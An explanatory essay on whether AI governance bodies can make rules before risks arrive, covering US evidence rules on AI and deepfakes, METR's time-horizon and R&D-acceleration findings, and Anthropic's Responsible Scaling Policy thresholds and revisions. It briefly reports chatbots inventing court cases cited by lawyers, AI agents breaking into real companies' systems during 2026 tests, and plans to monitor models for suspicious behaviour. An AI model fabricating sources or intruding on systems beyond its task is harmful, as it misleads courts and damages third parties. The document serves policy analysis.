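# Matching AI governance bodies to the speed at which a risk arrives

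## What does it mean for a governance body to act in time?

AI governance means making and enforcing rules for artificial intelligence, and a governance body here is any institution that makes or shapes those rules. Courts do this by deciding disputes, professional bodies by disciplining their members, legislatures by passing statutes, and regulators by filling in the details of those statutes. Governments also negotiate treaties, and AI companies publish policies for their own conduct. These bodies take anywhere from days to decades to produce a rule, while AI systems change within months, so it matters whether a body can have its rule in place before the harm it is meant to prevent.

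Deepfakes are AI-fabricated recordings or images that pass for real. Suppose a woman sues her former business partner and plays the court an audio clip in which the partner admits to fraud. The partner replies that AI made the clip.

A judge has to decide within days whether to admit a clip that may be a deepfake, after hearing both sides and perhaps an expert. The ruling applies only to the two parties, unless an appeal produces a precedent. Settling the question more generally requires a new rule of evidence, which in the US federal courts is drafted by a committee of judges and lawyers. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), the committee had worked on deepfakes at six meetings and had prepared, but not approved, a draft Rule 901(c).

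A bar association, the professional body for lawyers, would examine whether the lawyer who offered the clip asked where it came from. Its ethics committee could publish an opinion on what a careful lawyer checks before playing a recording in court. The association has no authority over the forger or the company whose software cloned the voice.

A legislature can act against both forgers and developers. It could make fabricating evidence with AI a specific crime, or require developers to mark synthetic audio. But first someone has to write a bill and find a majority for it. A treaty conference is relevant only when the problem crosses borders, such as when a forger in one country uses software from a second to deceive a court in a third. Delegates could agree that every state will punish such forgeries and help trace them, but the agreement wouldn't affect forgers until states had ratified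 the treaty and, in most cases, passed their own laws.

Other bodies could also help. The table lists the main instruments, whom each binds, and who can act when someone ignores it.

| Body | Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Judgment: a decision in one dispute | The parties, and lower courts where it sets a precedent | The court, through orders and penalties |
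| Court system | Court rule: a rule of procedure or evidence for handling cases | Judges and everyone who litigates before them | Trial judges, with appeal courts above them |
| Professional body | Professional code: the conduct rules of a licensed profession, with the official opinions that interpret them | Members of the profession | Disciplinary authorities, which can suspend a licence |
| Law reform body | Model law: a ready-made statute for legislatures to adopt | Nobody, until a legislature adopts it | Nobody, until then |
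| Law reform body | Restatement: an expert summary of judge-made law ("principles" say more about what the law should be) | Nobody, though courts may follow it | Courts, once a judgment takes over its wording |
| Legislature | Statute | Everyone in the territory whom the text covers | Regulators, prosecutors or private claimants, through the courts |
| Regulator | Regulation: a detailed rule under powers that a statute grants | The firms and people whom the statute covers | The regulator, subject to review by courts |
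| Treaty conference | Treaty: a written agreement between states | States that ratify it | Other states, and sometimes an international court |
| AI company | Frontier safety framework: a published plan for what the developer will do when its models reach stated levels of capability | The company, by its own choice | Its management, unless a law or contract gives outsiders a say |

A treaty or statute becomes binding when it enters into force, which can be well after the vote or signing.

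### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers sort these instruments into hard and soft law. Hard law is legally binding and usually precise, and someone has the power to interpret or enforce it. Soft law sets expectations that no court can directly enforce. The line between them is blurry, and Guzman and Meyer remarked in *International Soft Law* (2010) that scholars had reached no consensus on the concept.

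*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the hardness of a rule into three dimensions. Obligation is how far the rule legally binds the people or states it addresses. Precision is how clearly it spells out what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority it gives third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each comes in degrees and can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. Under this scheme, a rule is hard when all three dimensions are high, or at least obligation and delegation.

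The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is close to hard law. It legally binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU, and regulators and courts apply it. Providers of "high-risk" systems, for instance, must run a risk management system and meet data quality requirements. Both duties already appeared in all three of the negotiating texts described in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023). The Act is less strong on precision, since companies need official guidance to tell what some of its terms require. That doesn't make it soft law, because vague rules can be paired with a strong interpreter. Abbott and colleagues describe this as a common and effective way to deal with uncertainty, and give the main US antitrust statute as an example.

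The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is at the soft end. In it, governments at the first AI Safety Summit recognised that the most advanced AI poses particular safety risks, but it created no legal duty, set no threshold and gave nobody the power to judge whether a government had kept to it. Frontier safety frameworks are harder to place because they can be fairly precise about which capability triggers which safeguard, yet *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such risk management was still voluntary. It also found no established way to validate a developer's decision before release that a risk is acceptable.

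Hardness doesn't measure how much a rule requires or whether anyone obeys it. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. Soft law can also be enforced indirectly. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives the example of leading journals refusing stem cell papers from scientists who ignore the agreed research standards. But of the 634 soft law programmes for AI that Marchant and a colleague collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure that their commitments were met. Some soft rules later become binding, a change called hardening.

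### Why rules tend to come late

Marchant is the scholar most closely associated with the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Marchant told ASU News that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Marchant's chapter in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) argues that the gap is widening because computing power and biological knowledge grow exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts react more slowly than they did some decades ago. One of its examples is a US air pollution statute in which Congress tied the deadlines for clean air to a particular ozone standard but also ordered the environmental regulator to keep revising that standard.

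Something similar happened with the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and negotiators were still arguing over how to cover general-purpose models in the last weeks of 2023, according to Verfassungsblog.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a young technology is easy to change but nobody can yet foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms are plain, change has become expensive and slow. The reason is partly political, because companies, workers and users acquire an interest in keeping the technology, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains. Collingridge did not think the position hopeless, and Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of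 control* lists remedies that include keeping several technical options open and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched.

The newest of these ideas is the "evidence dilemma" of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit and draws on more than 100 experts. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. As an example of the first danger, Bengio and colleagues cite rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it runs, which such a threshold may miss.

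*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but a parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem and still face Collingridge's dilemma. It would not know what to forbid while a technology was new, and by the time it knew, too many people would depend on the technology.

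The evidence dilemma can arise even before anyone depends on a technology. A company can easily hold back a model it has not released, but it is hard for a regulator to know whether the company should. Developers hold test results that outsiders never see, so a rule requiring them to disclose those results would ease the dilemma even if parliaments acted no faster.

### Lead time and warning time

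None of this settles whether a given body will be too late for a given risk. A rough test needs only two durations. Warning time is the time between the first credible evidence of a dangerous capability and the point at which it can do serious harm. Lead time is the time a body needs from first noticing a problem to having a rule in effect, with the noticing itself counted in so that both clocks start together:

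lead time = noticing + deciding + drafting + adopting + taking effect

Noticing ends when the body puts the problem on its agenda, and deciding ends when it concludes that a rule is needed. Adopting covers public comment, votes and approvals. Taking effect covers any transition period or, for a treaty, the wait for ratifications. A body acts in time if its lead time is no longer than the warning time. This is a working definition, not an established legal test, and in practice the steps can overlap or start again.

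The US committee on evidence rules had still not produced a rule on AI 31 months after taking up the subject. Its draft, proposed Rule 707, would hold AI output to the reliability standards for expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. The committee took up AI in October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review. A first proposal followed in November 2024. The comment period ran from 16 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to The National Law Review. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the text and declined to send it forward, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026).

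Suppose someone releases a cheap voice-cloning tool whose output experts cannot tell from real speech, and 24 months later courts begin deciding lawsuits based on fabricated clips. The figures below are in months and are invented for a committee of this kind.

| Step | No preparation | Draft ready | Draft, public comment and trigger ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Deciding | 9 | 9 | 1 |
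| Drafting | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopting | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| Taking effect | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lead time | 42 | 36 | 22 |

With no preparation, the committee is 18 months late. With a standby rule, drafted in advance and kept for use when a stated need arises, it skips the drafting but is still 12 months late. To get under 24 months, the committee must also have taken public comment beforehand, which cuts six months from adoption, and have agreed on a trigger, a measurable condition that sets off the decision without a new debate.

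The deepfake draft, Rule 901(c), currently seems to fit the middle column. The committee chose in 2025 not to publish it for comment. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee reasoned that it now had a useful text for rapid use if problems arose. But the comment period alone took six months for Rule 707, so Rule 901(c) may take longer than the committee expects.

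A body's lead time depends on the instrument it uses. A court system that needs years to establish a rule can rule on a single clip in days. Warning time is harder to estimate, because nobody knows its length until the harm arrives and because it depends on what counts as credible evidence. The evidence dilemma applies here too, since a body that acts on weak early signs gains time but also responds to more false alarms.

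The test also assumes that a new rule is needed. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that one rarely is, because the general law of fraud, injury and contract already covers harms from new technology. This argument is quite persuasive for the forged clip, since deceiving a court with false evidence was illegal long before AI. It is less persuasive for sudden, very large harms, because compensation comes after the injury and, as Bengio and colleagues note, AI harms are often hard to trace to any one company's design choices.

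### What slow procedures buy

Acting early does little good if the rule is bad. Dickinson also complains that hasty statutes lock in early designs and favour large incumbents, who have the means to shape the rules. Acting quickly can also weaken democratic legitimacy. During the AI Act negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to let the Commission add or remove whole areas on the high-risk list by itself. A Verfassungsblog post supports such delegation as a solution to the pacing problem but concedes that it bypasses active approval by the elected Parliament and the member states, who can only object or revoke the delegation.

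Rule 707 is an example of how consultation can change a rule. Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" too broad, and some wanted a duty to warn the other side before offering AI evidence. The committee's new draft uses "artificial intelligence" instead, includes the duty to give notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result. The American Bar Association called the whole rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), and the committee planned a small conference for the autumn of 2026 to hear more. But the extra care takes time, and many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, told the committee that parties already offer AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

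## How quickly do risks from AI arrive?

Estimates of warning time depend on measures of how fast AI capabilities grow, because there is no direct record of it like the minutes that show how long a committee took to make a rule. The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person.

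### How METR measures time horizons

METR first pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length. When a task has no reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, as it did for 29% of the 228 tasks it used until the autumn of 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

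The AI model then gets the same instructions, usually in six separate runs per task, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person, the curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the model's ability and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80%, the left side is log 4, so the horizon is shorter.

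A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, because the tasks come with all the background they need.

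In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. By early 2026, after METR had added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, a LessWrong post was titled *metr time horizons now 10x year*. The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

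In the same update, models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. That is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to show.

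### How far the numbers hold up

Any single time horizon is a loose estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses the organization's estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all of the hard tasks. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. METR later labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it then had, and the November update added longer tasks.

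Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found that METR's curve also fits shorter tasks poorly. The curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, but in METR's data, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their alternative method predicts held-out results better than METR's and moves some models' horizons outside METR's original confidence intervals.

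The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every horizon were three times too long, the doubling time would still be the same. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and their direct estimates of AI ability, once rescaled, almost coincide with METR's horizons. But they also see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern, and a different pattern there would change the growth rate. The doubling time has also roughly halved since METR's first estimate. There is good evidence that horizons on checkable software tasks have been doubling every several months, but nobody can know that they will keep doubling every 3.6 months for three more years.

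*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that it is unclear what it means to say AI itself is improving exponentially, because no scale of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. I find no answer to this objection in the data, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that models complete much longer software tasks than they did a year ago.

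Benchmark projections may overstate the length of the tasks that AI models complete in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google on what their staff use AI for. Naam's reconstruction of the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gap is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections had implied.

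These ratios are rough, because Naam derives the benchmark side from a different index of AI capability and Anthropic has published no comparable data. But their direction fits METR's own finding that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. A harm that requires weeks of messy work in a real organisation may therefore arrive later than the graph suggests.

### How many doublings fit into a rulemaking

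At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 36-month rulemaking spans ten doublings, which is a 1,024-fold increase. The table shows the same calculation for some of the lead times already described, with the slower doubling time from 2025 for comparison.

| Process | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment on Rule 707 | 6 | 3 times | 2 times |
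| Invented deepfake committee with everything prepared | 22 | 69 times | 9 times |
| US evidence committee's work on AI, October 2023 to May 2026 | 31 | 390 times | 22 times |
| A three-year rulemaking | 36 | 1,024 times | 35 times |

A thousandfold increase in task length does not make AI a thousand times more harmful, because task length does not measure danger. A chatbot can invent a court case in seconds, and a model that can do a month of routine programming may be no help to someone building a weapon. The extrapolation also soon goes beyond the evidence. A thousand working weeks is about 20 years of one person's labour, and METR has no tasks that long to test. The calculation does show that a rule designed around the models available in its first month will apply to very different models by its last month.

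Particular harms give a better estimate of warning time. They have arrived in at least two ways so far, and many researchers expect another.

### Slow accumulation

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited them in filings. ChatGPT became public in November 2022. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after a filing cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. By the end of 2025, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred such cases from around the world.

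The first client had no warning time because the evidence of the risk arrived at the same time as the harm. For courts as a whole, the serious harm is the steady burden of checking filings for cases that don't exist, and that burden took about two years to build up. The dates are firm, but the two-year estimate is less certain because someone has to decide when a nuisance becomes serious, and the database contains only the invented cases that somebody caught.

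Many rulemakings take longer than two years, but a slow response to this risk is tolerable because each case does limited damage and gives everyone else a warning. Lawyers also already had a duty not to mislead the court.

### A step when a model is released

Some capabilities reach thousands of users on the day a developer releases a model. The clearest recent example is finding security flaws in software. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

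More known flaws do not necessarily lead to more attacks. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, though at that rate, doubling the number of known flaws still doubles the number exploited. Defenders use the same tools as attackers, and Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone.

VulnCheck attributes the surge to AI in general, so the surge doesn't prove that a single release caused a sudden jump. Benchmarks offer some support for that explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether the model was well above the earlier trend because it was larger than its predecessors. If so, progress might return to a slower pace with the next models. The jump may also look bigger than it was if Anthropic tuned the model to its own benchmarks.

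Warning time for AI risks begins when a company's own employees get access to a model. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that employees had access to Mythos Preview before its release. During that interval, the developer can test for dangerous skills while regulators may know nothing about the model. Outside testing takes time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single time horizon. Testing can also cause harm, as when AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

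If the developer restricts the new capability, the next deadline is when someone publishes an open-weight model that has the same capability. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months on its index of general capability. The gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

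Warning time for a restricted model is probably between three months and a year. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, it can be a few weeks. This estimate is only moderately firm because it combines average gaps in general ability with company test periods that outsiders mostly can't see. Even with a year's warning, a three-year rulemaking would finish too late.

### A jump from AI-accelerated research

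AI companies use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If that help makes the next model arrive sooner, and the next model helps even more, progress could speed up more than anyone would predict from past trends.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

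METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

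A one-off jump could explain part of this acceleration. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fit the data quite well. Growth would still have accelerated, but by less.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

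Readers cannot check the most important parts of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The remaining evidence supports the claim of faster progress better than the claim that AI caused it, since the redactions include the reasons for the 80% figure.

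Secrecy also delays the start of the public's warning time. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, and that METR calculated from it that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders learned of this in November, almost four months later.

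### Will the acceleration compound?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger effect on researchers.

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose that compute and efficiency used to contribute one unit of growth each. Doubling the total from two units to four then takes three units from efficiency, a threefold speed-up. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
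2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each. Tripling the output with no additional computing power therefore takes nine times the work, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is tenfold.

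Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold increase. Cotra writes that if better models keep raising that number, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

There are good reasons to doubt the inputs. Staff may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Anthropic itself warned that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstated the real gain. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. But sceptics have been wrong too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

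The main question is whether the help from each new model grows faster than the next improvement gets harder. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The November results on judgment, however, suggest that people may be the limiting step, because choosing what to study and deciding whether a result means anything are central to research, and models can't yet design a useful test.

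Forecasts differ accordingly. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude, the company's AI, will be leading its research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to automating it by the end of that year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

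The warning time for a jump, counted from METR's November report, is under a year on Cotra's extrapolation and more than a decade on Erdil's median. This is the least certain of the estimates, because it depends on a process that nobody has seen through to the end and on evidence that few people are allowed to read. The disagreement matters less than it seems for a slow governance body, because a 36-month rulemaking that begins in December 2026 ends in December 2029, and even Erdil gives about a one-in-five chance that the jump comes before then.

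## Do companies' own commitments hold until binding rules arrive?

Companies can change their own rules faster than any other governance body. Anthropic rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. Readers then found one of its definitions ambiguous, and a clearer version took effect on 2 April, according to the policy's revision history (Anthropic, 2026). The correction took at most 37 days, whereas the US committee on evidence rules had no rule on AI after 31 months.

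A company could probably act faster still. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its policy, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The company can publish the new text as late as the day it takes effect, so there is no notice period. This speed also makes it possible for a company to drop a promise soon after adopting it.

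### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework connects a level of capability to a safeguard. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, handles chemical and biological weapons roughly as follows.

1. The threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
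2. Staff test each model and gather other evidence about what it can do. The policy doesn't fix the tests in advance. Anthropic gave up that approach in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often.
3. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic keeps certain safeguards in place. These include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), limits on who can use the model without them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's weights.
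4. Staff set out the evidence in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release go ahead.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that holds a special share in the company, normally receive the report after that decision. They must approve it themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

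### The threshold for accelerating research

A separate threshold covers AI that speeds up AI research, the process that could produce a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic can reach it in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI might dramatically accelerate progress, which requires two conditions:

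- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

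Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

When Anthropic decides it has reached the threshold, it plans to have logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and internal testers who are better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try.

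For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. Under this standard, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a hostile state or the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

Crossing the threshold also does not automatically stop development. Anthropic promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. When all competitors near the threshold have strong safety measures, it also promises to delay if necessary to match them. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

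### Has Anthropic already crossed it?

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. The statement appears in an amended filing for its planned share offering, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares with the first version from a week earlier. Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. According to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), the company was still assessing the data and had not designated any current model as over the threshold.

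In the filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had failed in the past to notice large accelerations in its research when they happened, and that it might do so again, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Lead time includes the time taken to notice a problem, so a company that can rewrite its policy in a month gains little from that speed if it recognises the problem several months late.

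The warning is only modest evidence that the threshold is close. US securities law makes a company liable to investors for materially false statements in such a filing, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful than in a blog post. But the same law also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, and sceptics may see the warning as advertising, since self-improving AI excites investors.

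Four days later, Cotra went further and argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, because METR's central findings, that the pace had doubled and that AI was the main cause, meet the policy's two conditions. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and had not seen METR's unredacted report on Anthropic.

Cotra's reading fits the policy's wording. The second condition is easy to meet, because it requires only that AI is a *plausible* cause. Whether the first is met is less certain, because METR's plausible range extends well below a doubling. The policy also requires signs of further acceleration. If Anthropic's progress jumped once and then grew steadily at less than double the old rate, as one reading of METR's data suggests, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold.

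More evidence might settle the technical question, but under the policy only Anthropic's determination counts. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that, in its own judgment, has crossed this threshold, and when the public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but METR and governments cannot. Anthropic has done more than this minimum by letting METR's team work inside the company before declaring any model over the threshold.

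### Rules that change as the models improve

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The threshold for AI research has changed repeatedly.

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
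| February 2026 | Described the speed-up as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Specified that overall progress must double, not just researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Excluded cases where AI helps greatly but overall progress is steady or slowing |
| November 2026 | Told investors that it was considering changes to keep humans in control of developing frontier models |

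The April version resolved the ambiguity by choosing what Cotra calculates is a much higher bar, which Anthropic says it had meant all along. The July change also has a sensible reason behind it, because the threshold is supposed to detect AI progress that feeds on itself, and steady progress is poor evidence of that. Still, both changes made the threshold harder to reach as the company was getting closer to it. On 10 February, two weeks before the complete rewrite, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that the previous version of the threshold had been reached, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

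The rewrite also removed the policy's best-known promise. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made no sense to keep such a promise alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues more fully that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

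Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought the promises were binding.

That impression is the main concern of a critical reply, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, which asks whether Anthropic broke its promises and how much it benefited from people relying on them. Reliance matters for governance because legislators who believe a company will stop at a dangerous point have less reason to write a law requiring it to. Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But the same argument applies to any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage to competitors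 who haven't made it, so outsiders should expect companies to abandon such promises when competition is fiercest.

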